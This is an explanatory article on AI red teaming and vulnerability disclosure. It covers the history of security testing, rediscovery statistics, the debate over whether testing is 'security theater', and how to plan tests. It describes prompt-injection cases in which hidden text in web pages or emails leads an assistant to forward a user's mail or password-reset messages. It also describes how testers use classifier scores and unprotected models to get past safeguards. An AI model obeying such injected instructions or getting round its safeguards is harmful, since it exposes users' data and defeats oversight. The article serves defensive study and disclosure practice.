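# Red teaming and vulnerability disclosure: finding, reporting and publishing ways to manipulate AI systems

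## What red teaming and vulnerability disclosure are, and where they come from

In red teaming, people attack a system with its owner's permission to find ways of making it fail. In vulnerability disclosure, someone who has found a weakness reports it to the organisation that can fix it, and sometimes to the public too. Both practices developed in computer security, and AI companies have adopted them along with most of the vocabulary.

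Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) recall in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term "red teaming" unless they had worked in the military or in security. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a large hacker conference, hosted the biggest AI red-teaming exercise held up to that point. The systems at issue are mostly large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text and reply to whatever a user types. Some now also act as assistants that read web pages, open email and run other software on a user's behalf, which gives an attacker more targets.

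### Two ways to manipulate a model

Suppose a company has trained its chatbot not to help anyone make a poison. A user asks for help making one, and the chatbot refuses. He keeps rephrasing the request, and after an hour he gets an answer he can use. He has found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak, which also works for malware, fraud and a wide range of other harmful requests, would be far more useful to him.

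Prompt injection turns a model against its user through instructions hidden in material the model reads. Suppose a woman asks an assistant with access to her email to summarise a web page about hotels. Whoever wrote the page has hidden an instruction in it, in type she will never notice, to forward her recent messages to an outside address. The assistant takes in the page and her request as one stream of text and forwards the messages as instructed. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak, but here she is the victim and may never learn that anything happened.

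Adversarial inputs and data poisoning are two older, related kinds of attack. An adversarial input is an image, sound or text that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misreads it. In data poisoning, someone plants material in a model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves.

A safeguard is any measure that keeps an AI system from harmful behaviour, and developers usually combine several. In refusal training, the developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests, which changes the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A safety classifier is a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. Monitoring means reviewing how people use the service and closing the accounts of those who abuse it, which may come too late to stop the first misuse. A jailbreak that defeats the refusal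 training can still fail if the classifier blocks the answer, so the significance of a tester's reported success depends on which safeguards were switched on.

Testers call an attack adaptive if its author designed it with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve a stated goal. It does not measure capability gain, which is what a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what available tools already allow. For example, a jailbroken model that recites a chemistry textbook gives the attacker little he could not get from a library.

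### Who tests, and on what terms

Four arrangements for finding weaknesses are easy to mix up, partly because the same people often work in all of them.

A penetration test is a time-limited, authorised attempt to break into a defined system, and it ends in a report. The *penetration testing* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines it as a test in which assessors try to defeat a system's security features, typically under specific constraints. In most tests, the testers look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single weakness would.

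A red team has a wider brief than a penetration tester. NIST's *red team* entry defines it as a group authorised to emulate a potential adversary's attack on an organisation's security as a whole. It aims to show what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders (the "blue team") under operating conditions. A penetration tester might report that a server has a vulnerability, while a red team would exploit it and see whether anyone noticed.

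AI developers use the term "red teaming" more loosely. Majumdar and colleagues' working definition is structured testing to find flaws in AI systems, typically in a controlled environment and with the developer's collaboration. They think the practice has become too narrow. In their account, red teaming began as a way to challenge a plan's assumptions before anyone carried it out, but AI companies mostly attack a finished model and pay little attention to the product, staff and users around it. They have a point about the history, since by the older standard much of what is now called red teaming would be a penetration test of a model. But the looser usage is now established, and "red teaming" in a developer's safety document usually means attacks on the model.

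Unlike penetration testing and red teaming, the other two arrangements involve people the organisation hasn't hired. A vulnerability disclosure programme invites outsiders to report what they find at any time and sets rules for doing so. The clearest template is *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (2020), in which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal civilian agencies to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy. Each agency had to state which systems outsiders may test and by what methods, where to send a report, and when to expect an acknowledgement. It also had to commit not to pursue legal action over research that it judged a good-faith effort to follow the policy. A promise not to sue, ban or report a researcher who tests in good faith within stated rules is called a safe harbour. CISA's stated reason for requiring one was that people who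 fear a lawsuit may not report what they have found.

In a bug bounty, the organisation pays outsiders for valid reports of flaws within a stated scope. Payment can attract people who would not otherwise have looked, CISA noted, but it can also bring in many poor submissions. Some bounties are open to everyone and some only to invited researchers. Usage of these terms also varies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*, a White House budget office memorandum issued on the same day as CISA's directive counted open disclosure policies, bounties and penetration tests as parts of a vulnerability disclosure programme.

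In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Some of the rest had only a contact address with a few lines of text.

### From Multics to the 90-day deadline

Majumdar and colleagues trace the name "red team" to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy. In American Cold War simulations, red stood for the Soviet Union. By the 1980s, the National Security Agency was using red teams to assess the security of classified computer systems.

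Computer specialists had been doing the same work for a decade by then, under the name "tiger team". The best-documented early case is an attack on Multics, an operating system that let many users share one large machine. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with Secret and Top Secret clearances to use a single computer in the Pentagon, because running a separate machine for each level of secrecy was expensive. One official estimate put the cost to the Air Force at perhaps $100 million a year. The Air Force proposed a project to strengthen Multics. Two of the testers, Karger and Schell (2002), recalled in *Thirty Years Later* that the manufacturer, Honeywell, at first declined, saying Multics was already secure enough. The Air Force therefore ran the penetration test to produce evidence that it was not.

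In *Multics Security Evaluation*, Karger and Schell (1974) reported weaknesses in the hardware, software and operating procedures. They also planted a trap door, a hidden way in, on a development machine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and then confirmed that Honeywell had shipped it to the Pentagon with the regular software. Their report hinted at the trap door, but nobody found it until about a year after publication, during an audit at a General Motors site. Karger and Schell concluded that Multics was markedly better than its contemporaries but still unfit for an open setting where some users had no clearance. Honeywell improved the system's security, and the stronger version earned a government security rating in the mid-1980s.

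Karger and Schell made two points in their 1974 report that still hold. The first is that a tiger team can show that vulnerabilities exist but cannot prove that there are none. The second is a complaint that managers were reluctant to release the details after testers broke into their systems. Karger and Schell wrote that concealment "does nothing to deter a sophisticated penetrator" and slows down the people working on a proper solution. Locksmiths had argued about disclosure in the nineteenth century, when some of them wanted to keep the weaknesses of locks within the trade.

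For a long time, people who found a security flaw in someone else's software had no obvious place to report it. That began to change in November 1988, after the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, spread across the early internet. In response, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) set up at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC takes reports of flaws, works privately with the company responsible, and publishes an account, usually together with the company's notice to its customers.

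Some researchers posted flaws publicly on the Bugtraq mailing list, and later on one called Full Disclosure. Full disclosure means publishing a flaw in detail as early as possible, whether or not a fix exists. Its supporters argued that users have a right to know what attackers may already know, and that a company under no public pressure has little reason to spend money on fixes. In 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, attacked the practice in an essay as "information anarchy". His alternative was called responsible disclosure, which implied that other approaches were irresponsible. Microsoft itself later asked people to say "coordinated" instead.

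Coordinated disclosure means telling the developer about a flaw first and publishing after a fix or an agreed delay. The embargo is the period in which those who know of the flaw agree not to publish it. A developer who controls the publication date can postpone it indefinitely, so fixed deadlines were introduced. CERT/CC typically publishes 45 days after its first attempt at contact when a company cannot be reached or will not act. The best-known deadline is the 90 days set by Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products. If the developer has not released a fix within 90 days of being notified, the team publishes the details anyway. For a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, the deadline is usually seven days. Hard cases can take longer. Meltdown and Spectre, design flaws in processor chips from several manufacturers, stayed under embargo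 for about seven months.

The compromise gives the developer time to fix a flaw before the public learns of it, but sets a date for publication. Governments have since written parts of it into law and regulation. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common form for reporting AI flaws, lists examples, including the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires software manufacturers to run a coordinated disclosure process.

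### How an AI flaw differs from a software bug

These disclosure practices assume that a vulnerability is a mistake in a known version of a program, which a second person can reproduce and a programmer can correct. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue (CVE), started in 1999, gives each publicly known vulnerability a number, and a companion system scores its severity. AI vulnerabilities fit the catalogue badly. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) identifies only two entries for machine learning. One was for an email filter that attackers could imitate by collecting enough of its scores, and even then it was hard to judge how much harm the weakness could do. CERT/CC published a notice about a way to get malicious software past a commercial detector, but the flaw received no CVE number.

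For this reason many writers on AI prefer the broader word "flaw". Longpre and colleagues define it as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw can be unintentional and may not have hurt anyone yet, whereas an incident is an event that has already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. For example, a jailbreak known only to its finder is a flaw but not an incident.

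People disagree about whether AI flaws need their own rules. Piao and colleagues describe a view that the mechanism hardly matters, so a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model. That seems right for prompt injection, where an outsider gains access to something belonging to the user. It works less well for jailbreaks, where the problem is what the model will produce for someone entitled to use it. Vendors appear to make a similar distinction. Of their policies that addressed AI flaws, 71% included prompt injection in their scope and only 27% included jailbreaking.

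The most basic difference between an AI flaw and a standard software bug is that the AI flaw works with some probability. A standard bug gives the same result under the same conditions, but a language model may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth. A low success rate is therefore poor protection when an attacker can retry freely. If a jailbreak succeeds on 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300.

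Because AI systems are probabilistic, one bad answer proves little. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. Everyone expects it to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message is nearly useless to the developer, while a report of an easy way to get any message through is valuable. They add that some failures are unacceptable even once, so no single threshold can determine when a mistake becomes a flaw.

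Models are also harder to repair than ordinary software. A programmer can often fix a bug by changing a few lines of code, but no particular line of a model contains the jailbreak. Cattell and colleagues list retraining, a change of architecture and even a redefinition of the model's purpose as possible remedies. Adding or adjusting a classifier is quicker and leaves the underlying model unchanged. When the model runs on the company's own servers, a fix reaches every user at once, without anyone having to install it as they would a software patch. But outsiders often cannot tell which version they are using, and after a change the person who found the problem may be unable to reproduce it or show that it ever existed.

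An AI flaw may also transfer between models. Longpre and colleagues describe universal flaws that affect many general-purpose systems at once, so the finder has to report them separately to each affected developer. Ordinary software has shared flaws too, as Meltdown showed, but catalogues of software vulnerabilities include a standard list of products, so an organisation can look up whether it is exposed. No comparable list exists for jailbreaks, and the practical way to learn whether another company's model is vulnerable is to try the jailbreak on it.

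Using a jailbreak also tends to take less skill than exploiting a software bug, which usually requires some programming or a tool that someone else has programmed. A jailbreak may consist of ordinary sentences. Finding it can be difficult, and some attacks depend on long automated searches, but anyone who can type or paste can use the text once it exists. Longpre and colleagues observe that many jailbreaks go straight onto social media, partly because researchers do not know where else to send them.

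Finally, the developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anybody can download, can neither recall nor patch the copies already downloaded. Old versions of ordinary software also stay in use, but the owner of a vulnerable server generally wants the patch because he is the one at risk. A person who keeps a downloaded model to get forbidden answers from it is the attacker, and has every reason to keep the flawed version. An embargo on that flaw can protect people who have not heard of it yet and give the developer time to improve the next release, but it cannot end with a fix that reaches the copies in use, as software embargoes are meant to.

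## Why attacking a system is thought to make it safer

The usual argument for paying people to attack a system assumes that the developer can repair the flaws they find, which is one reason it fits open-weight models so badly. It also assumes, though people seldom say so, that someone hostile will find any flaw testers miss, that developers fix the flaws they learn about, that every fix leaves attackers less to find, and that designers are poor judges of their own defences, so other people have to do the attacking.

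All four can fail, even though they sound like common sense. How much testing helps can depend heavily on quantities that testers rarely know, such as the total number of flaws. Suppose a system has 50 flaws, all equally easy to find. Testers find 10 at random, and the developer fixes them. If attackers later look for flaws and come across 5 of the original 50 at random, on average one of those five will already have been fixed (5 × 10/50 = 1). If the system had 5,000 flaws instead, the average would be only 0.01 (5 × 10/5,000). To bring it back to one, testers would have to find 1,000 different flaws instead of 10, and the developer would have to fix them all.

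Testing could be more effective in two cases. Each fix might also close 100 similar flaws, so that ten fixes close about 1,000 and the expected number of the attackers' flaws that get closed returns to roughly one. Or 50 of the 5,000 flaws might be so much easier to find that both sides find only those, and the other 4,950 hardly matter. The value of testing therefore depends on the size of the pool, on whether testers and attackers find the same flaws, and on how far a fix generalises. Even in these two cases, attackers who may need only one working flaw still have four out of five.

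### Whether fixes use up the supply

Most of the evidence on these quantities comes from ordinary software. In 2004 the security researcher Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, tried to measure whether the large effort that went into finding and fixing flaws was doing any good. He imagined someone who has just found a flaw and can either report it or keep quiet. If he reports it, the developer announces a fix, attackers learn of the flaw from the announcement, and they break into machines whose owners are slow to install the fix. Call the cost of those break-ins *B*. If he keeps quiet, nothing happens unless a criminal finds the same flaw, which has probability *p*. The criminal and his associates then exploit it in private, at a cost *A*, until somebody notices, and after that the public phase follows as before. Reporting lowers the expected cost of break-ins only if

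*p* × (*A* + *B*) > *B*.

This condition is hard to meet. If private exploitation does a quarter as much damage as public exploitation (an invented figure), *p* has to exceed 80% for reporting to do more good than harm.

Rescorla had no direct measure of *p*, so he estimated it from how fast flaws run out. If a program has a limited number of flaws and people keep removing them, new discoveries should become rarer, and the rate of decline indicates how soon someone will find any particular flaw. If discoveries do not become rarer, the number of flaws is effectively unlimited and two people will hardly ever find the same one.

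He took a public index of vulnerabilities run by NIST, kept the programs with the most entries, and worked out when each flaw had first shipped, which left him with 1,391 flaws. For four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, he counted the discoveries in each quarter after release. Neither straight lines nor decay curves fitted to those counts showed a statistically significant decline. He also grouped the flaws by the year in which they first shipped. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 flaws showed a clear decline. Pooling everything did produce a downward curve, but a misleading one, since a program released in 2000 could not yet have any five-year-old flaws to discover. Even that curve implied a half-life of nearly three years. (The paper itself gives two and a half years in one place and three and a half in another.)

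Rescorla thought that reporting flaws was hard to justify even if their supply was slowly running out. If criminals eventually find every flaw, keeping quiet only postpones the damage, but most people would rather suffer damage later than now. With future damage discounted at 3% a year, reporting would be worthwhile only if a criminal's discovery did about 12% more damage than a researcher's, and he doubted that the difference was that large.

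He concluded that he could not find the benefit in the data, which is a weaker claim than saying there was none. He also made two exceptions that matter for AI. First, his argument covered the routine publication of new examples of known kinds of flaw, and he thought research into new kinds might well be worthwhile. Second, the calculation changes if a developer can fix a flaw without announcing it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can often do this, because users have nothing to install and attackers have no announcement to read. That removes much of *B* but does not change the size of the pool.

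Two years later, Ozment and Schechter studied the same question with better records in *Milk or Wine*. They chose OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long put security first, because they reasoned that if flaws were not running out there, they were unlikely to be running out anywhere. They started with the version released in May 1998 and followed it through seven and a half years and fifteen releases. Rescorla's index often listed only recent versions of a program as affected, which made old flaws look new. Ozment and Schechter instead traced each flaw back through the source code to the release that introduced it.

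Of the 140 flaws counted, 87 had been there from the start. Reports of those old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. According to the only statistical model that fitted the data, about two thirds of the old flaws had already been found, and the expected wait for the next report had grown from about 20 days to about 42. The number left to find was therefore finite and shrinking, but half of the old flaws that were reported had gone unreported for at least 2.6 years.

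A fall in reports can also mean that people have stopped looking. Ozment and Schechter acknowledged that they had no measure of how many people searched, for how long, or how skilled they were. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had received little attention until 2014, when researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a serious flaw in it. By the end of 2016, according to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020), OpenSSL's developers were making three times as many changes a month, and people had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. The count of known flaws rose while the software was improving.

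Still, Ozment and Schechter's result deserves more weight than Rescorla's, because their dates are better and a longer study supports their result. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. OpenBSD and Firefox both became less vulnerable over time, although newer code was not necessarily more secure than old code.

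It is less clear whether depletion carries over to AI. OpenBSD's old flaws ran out because developers kept the old code, and 61% of the lines in the final version had not changed since the first. Retraining a model changes its parameters throughout, and the new model may have new flaws as well as some of the old ones. Depletion was also slow in OpenBSD, where developers repaired only 16 of the 87 old flaws in roughly the first year of the study. At that pace, a developer who replaced a model every year would retire each one before most of its flaws were discovered.

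### How often two people find the same flaw

Rescorla's critics focused mainly on his assumption that people find flaws in random order. Simon (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a mailing-list thread named after Rescorla's paper, wrote that in his experience the bugs he found were very much the ones that others were likely to find. Rescorla replied that the question was open and that nobody had studied it enough. People who shared Simon's view later often cited Heartbleed, a flaw that sat in OpenSSL for about three years until an engineer at Google and a Finnish security firm found it separately, within days of each other. Ozment also reported strong anecdotal evidence in his doctoral dissertation that people working independently find the same flaws.

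Two studies published in 2017 estimated how often someone else finds the same flaw, and their estimates conflict. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, written by Ablon and Bogart for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, examined 207 zero-days, which are flaws that the developer does not know about and so has had zero days to fix. The flaws came from a private research group and spanned 14 years. An average of 5.76% became public over a year because someone else had found them, and fewer than 1% did over 90 days. The flaws lasted 6.9 years on average, but The Intercept (2017) noted that a quarter lasted less than 18 months and another quarter lasted a decade or more.

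*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted duplicate reports instead. It examined 2,679 flaws, nearly all rated high or critical, from the records of Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL. For 340 of them, or 12.7%, two separate parties had reported the flaw before the fix became public. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. Within three months of the first report, 9.5% of Chrome flaws and 20.2% of Android flaws had been rediscovered, against RAND's figure of less than 1%. OpenSSL had only 2 duplicates among 57 flaws, but its records are incomplete and list only one finder for Heartbleed, which two parties found independently.

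Both figures are less reliable than they look. Herr and colleagues revised their first version because they had relied on Chrome's own "duplicate" labels, some of which marked bugs that Google's automated testing had found twice or that one person had reported twice. Checking by hand lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three percentage points. Their method also misses people who find a flaw after the fix is released, since they have little reason to report it. RAND's method misses anyone who finds a flaw and keeps it secret, as criminals and intelligence agencies have strong reasons to do.

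Most of the gap probably comes from the kind of flaw in each sample. Ablon and Bogart wanted a collection like the one a government might hold for breaking into computers, and such flaws are likely to be harder to find than most. Herr and colleagues studied whatever flaws people reported to developers. Figures they got from Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, support this explanation. Duplicates occurred for 16.9% of its most severe flaws, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two grades down. *Taking Stock* is therefore more useful to a tester who wants to know how soon a stranger will find an ordinary flaw, while RAND's number is more useful to someone worried about a state's secret tools.

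Both estimates are too low to support the claim that "someone will find it anyway" about one flaw in one year. Of ten flaws that testers find and a developer fixes, another party would have found about 1.3 at the average rate of 12.7% in *Taking Stock*, and about 0.6 within a year at RAND's rate. Not all of those finders would have been attackers. But 12.7% is far more overlap than random search in an enormous pool would produce, so people evidently look in some of the same places. They may do so partly because they follow one another. Herr and colleagues mention that when a well-known researcher finds a series of flaws in one component, everybody else learns where to look, in which case the later finds are not strictly independent.

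Jailbreaks are probably rediscovered too, perhaps more often than software flaws, because people post them openly and others adapt them. Automated search could further increase the overlap between what testers and attackers find. Herr and colleagues counted a flaw as rediscovered even when both parties found it with the same tool, and they observed that criminals are likely to have any widely available tool too. The more closely testers imitate the attackers they expect, the more of those attackers' methods they will find first. The rediscovery percentages for software come from browsers and operating systems, and there is no good reason to apply them to a chatbot.

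### Reports nobody acts on, and designers who trust their own work

Finding a flaw makes a system safer only if someone acts on the report. Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to track what testers find, rank it by risk, put fixes in place and check that the fixes have not caused new problems. Without these steps, they say, red teaming is "performative". They do not expect an organisation to fix everything, and some risks may be worth accepting. The argument that attacking a system makes it safer therefore applies only to the flaws that the developer chooses to fix, which may be far fewer than the testers reported.

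Considerable historical evidence supports the premise about designers. Honeywell gave assurances that Multics was secure enough, but the Air Force's testers found that it was not. Majumdar and colleagues give a military parallel from 1973, when Israeli analysts agreed, shortly before the Yom Kippur War, that Arab troop movements were no threat. Israeli intelligence later set up a unit to argue against the prevailing view.

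Evidence from software suggests that any one group of reviewers will miss flaws that another group will find, whether or not the first group designed the system. OpenBSD's developers audited its security extensively before the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, and the 87 old flaws were still in the code afterwards. Rescorla mentions vulnerabilities in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines, that its team had inherited from an earlier program and missed in its own audits. Much of the code in both projects came from other people, so blindness to one's own mistakes does not fully explain what the auditors missed. This is a reason to use several groups of testers and to distrust a clean result from any one of them. Contests and adaptive attacks test AI defences in the same way, but more harshly.

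### The charge of "security theater"

A language model accepts any text, so people can word a request in more ways than anyone could list, whereas a program has a finite number of lines. Miessler (2025), in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*, quotes a critic, Disesdi Susanna Cox, who argues that hardening a system against 50,000 hostile prompts would still leave a nearly infinite number of variants. If she is right, there are so many flaws that fixing ten or ten thousand makes no visible difference. Cox calls AI red teaming mostly security theater, a show of protection that reassures people without making them safer.

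She is right about the number of prompts, but prompts may not be the right thing to count. Once a classifier has learned to recognise a trick, it may block a thousand rewordings of it, much as adding one missing check to a program may block a thousand different malicious files. There are far fewer tricks than prompts, though nobody knows how many. How much testing improves safety then depends on whether fixes stop the trick itself or only the wordings that testers submitted.

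Miessler, who works in AI security, replies that no security is absolute and that defences which stop 50% to 90% of attacks still cut the risk considerably. Those percentages are his illustration, and how much such defences help depends on how easily an attacker can try again. If a fix cuts an attack's success rate from 50% to 5%, the attacker needs an average of 20 attempts instead of 2. That adds only a few minutes if he can retry without limit and nobody is watching, but he may have to find another target if the developer closes accounts after a handful of suspicious requests.

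*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) makes a more careful version of the charge. It surveys the research literature and examines public accounts of six exercises, including Microsoft's test of Bing Chat, OpenAI's test of GPT-4 and the event at DEF CON. Although all were called red teaming, the exercises had little else in common. Some ran for a single round, while others used early results to decide where to look next. Specialists usually had plenty of time and sometimes received a version of the model without its safeguards. Crowdsourced testers had little time, and some kept returning to subjects where harmful answers were easy to get, so harder areas may have gone untested. In the invented example, hurried testers find the 50 easy flaws, which gives some protection against hurried attackers but very little against patient ones.

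Outsiders also could not easily judge what the exercises had achieved. Feffer and colleagues found no common standard for reporting them. Only three of the six led to published examples of the harmful behaviour testers found, though for one of those three, all 38,961 attacks are public.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (2024) argues that using red teaming as a catch-all answer to every regulatory worry about a model's safety verges on security theater. One example is the 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, which mentioned red teaming eight times but left open who should do it, how, and what should follow. The paper allows that companies may use red teaming effectively in private, and it could draw only on what they had chosen to disclose. It is therefore good evidence that public claims about red teaming went beyond what the public record supported,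 but it does not show that the testing itself failed. Practitioners concede some of this criticism. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account of Microsoft's own work, acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether current efforts are effective.

Testing can also help in ways that do not depend on finding and fixing every flaw. One is that a single flaw can reveal a whole class. Ariel Waissbein argued in the 2004 thread, in a message that Rescorla quoted, that the real gain comes when security researchers learn from mistakes, build a theory of them and solve a well-defined problem for good. Rescorla's own exception for new kinds of flaw is consistent with this. The first person to show that an AI assistant could follow instructions in a web page helped defenders more than the thousandth, because developers who had never considered the possibility could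 then design against it.

Testing can also make attacks harder without making them impossible. In OpenBSD, the time between reports doubled even though a third of the old flaws probably remained. If people were searching about as hard as before, each flaw took twice as much work to find. Schechter had earlier proposed measuring security by the labour needed to find a flaw, estimated from the price of undiscovered flaws in a market set up for them. However, Rescorla cites an argument that testing a large system soon brings diminishing returns, once the obvious bugs are gone.

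Finally, a test can help developers decide whether to release a system. The findings on Multics would have been useful to the Air Force even if Honeywell had never fixed anything. An AI developer can likewise respond to findings by delaying a model, restricting who may use it or leaving out a feature. A test that finds no flaws is weaker evidence than one that finds some, as Karger and Schell pointed out, and weaker still if the test was short. Feffer and colleagues want developers to decide before a test what level of risk they would accept, and to record afterwards how much time, computing power and expertise the testers had.

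## Planning a test: the goal, the testers, their access and their legal protection

Feffer and colleagues want developers to decide before a test what level of risk they would accept. A developer can't do that until it knows which attack it is worried about. Security specialists describe the attack in a threat model, which sets out who the attacker is, what he wants, what access he has and how much time and money he can spend. The testers also need a rule for deciding whether an attack has worked, and they need it before they start, because afterwards it is tempting to count whatever they found as a success.

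### From a vague goal to a testable one

Suppose a company is about to release an assistant that reads its customers' email and can write and send replies. The managers want to know whether it is "secure against prompt injection". No test could answer that question as it stands, because prompt injections can have very different consequences. An instruction hidden in an email might make the assistant end its summary with a joke, which few customers would care about, or make it send a customer's bank statements to a stranger.

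A testable version starts with a particular attacker, such as a fraudster who can email the customer but has never seen the company's code. He wants password-reset messages, which would let him take over the customer's accounts elsewhere. The attack succeeds if the assistant, without the customer's approval, sends the text of such a message to an address he controls. If the assistant only drafts the email, the testers note it but do not count it as a success. Two testers get a week to write 200 emails. They try each one 20 times because the model may react differently each time, and they use a fresh copy of the mailbox for each attempt. They attack the product as customers will get it, with its classifier on.

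This plan still has a mistake. The fraudster can send the same email to 100,000 customers, so an email that works 1% of the time gets him into about 1,000 mailboxes. That email has an 82% chance of failing 20 times in a row (0.99²⁰), in which case the testers would discard it. They would need about 300 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. If the attacker instead wants the mail of one particular executive, he can send only a few odd emails before she notices, so a 1% success rate is of little use. The planners have to decide how the attacker works before anyone sets the budget.

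Success is also hard to define because forwarding email is one of the assistant's features. Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's intent (its stated purpose) and scope (the limits of its intended operation), and they want developers to write both down. Here the company would have to specify whose instructions the assistant should follow, since forwarding a message is correct when the customer asks for it but a flaw when the request comes from the text of an incoming email. Cattell and colleagues would also let the scope expand to include common uses that the developer did not foresee, such as customers letting the assistant pay their invoices. Majumdar and colleagues add that the people responsible should state what the system must never do, because this often reveals unnoticed assumptions.

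Testers don't have the time or money to run most of the tests they could think of. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, passes on advice from its French counterpart, INESIA, that evaluators with limited resources should first work out which decision the results will inform. For example, if a company will launch its assistant on Monday whatever the results, a test that could only justify a delay wastes a week, but a test that helps the company decide which features to switch off is still useful.

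A short test can reveal a potential weakness in a system's design even if it finds few vulnerabilities. According to VentureBeat, the research organisation FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a web browser on the user's behalf, and found only three partial vulnerabilities. But its researchers also noticed that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which they considered a potential single point of failure.

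### Choosing the testers

The company's own staff can start at once, know how the assistant works and already have a duty to keep the company's secrets. They can also keep testing after the launch. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes automated red teaming that OpenAI runs on its browser agent to find and patch exploits before criminals use them.

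However, Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, argued that results can be biased when companies write their own tests and grade themselves. Her keynote is summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. Employees may also lack the necessary knowledge. Majumdar and colleagues cite research suggesting that most employee red teamers know little about linguistics, law, history or ethics, and that most testing covers only English.

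Contractors bring specialist skills, and a contract can bind them to confidentiality. But they depend on clients for future work and may lose it if they embarrass one. Invited experts, such as chemists or speakers of a less common language, can fill gaps, but the developer picks them too. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its access programmes, while people without connections might never hear back. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues drew this from informal discussions with one another and with other colleagues, so it can't establish how common favouritism was, though even a false impression could put applicants off.

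A government institute doesn't need the developer's money, and its staff may know more than any company about intelligence work or weapons. But UK AISI's arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary, so either company could end them. An institute concerned with national security also has little reason to spend a month testing an email assistant.

Members of the public in a bug bounty cost little until they find something, but they can't keep an unreleased product secret. In Anthropic's experience, public bounties bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding subtle attacks that require deep technical knowledge. The email company might therefore use its own staff first, to avoid paying outsiders for flaws that an employee could find in an afternoon. It could then bring in a contractor just before the release and open a bounty afterwards.

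*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* sorts candidates for designing tests by whether they are capable and whether they are suitable. These criteria can conflict, because a company's engineers are often the most capable of testing its product but the least suitable for vouching for it. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, partly accepts this. Its *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* lists independence of method and extra expertise among the possible benefits of outside assessment, but only "in appropriate contexts".

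Testers also have secrets to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that people cannot fully trust an evaluation if the evaluators lack privacy. If the email company can read the testers' attacks in its logs, it could block those exact emails before the week ends, and the assistant would look safer than it is. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for dangerous biological capabilities, keeps some of its tasks entirely private. It compares each model's results on these tasks with its results on the others, and gives developers only overall scores.

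### What the testers can see

Testers who have access only to the finished product know little more about it than a customer does. They often can't tell why it refused a request. Longpre and colleagues point out that a filter may have caught the request, the model may have declined it, or the interface may have cut off the answer. A tester would need to try something different in each case.

Government testers have had much more access and information. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits Anthropic and OpenAI with giving the institute the in-depth access it needed, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI),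 prototypes of its classifiers before release. It also gave them documents on the safeguards' design, their known vulnerabilities and the specific requests Anthropic prohibited.

The testers also received several versions of the model, from unprotected to fully protected. They could develop an attack on the unprotected version, then adapt it to get past increasingly strong defences. The unprotected version also helped them judge how harmful an answer was and what the model could do. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI likewise gave the British government safeguard prototypes and stripped-down models to test whether GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent would help someone make biological weapons.

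Anthropic also let the testers see its classifiers' scores as they worked. Suppose a classifier blocks any request that scores above 0.5. A tester with only the product sees only that each reworded request is blocked. If he can see the score fall from 0.97 to 0.80, he knows that the last change helped and can build on it, so he may need far fewer attempts to get past the classifier.

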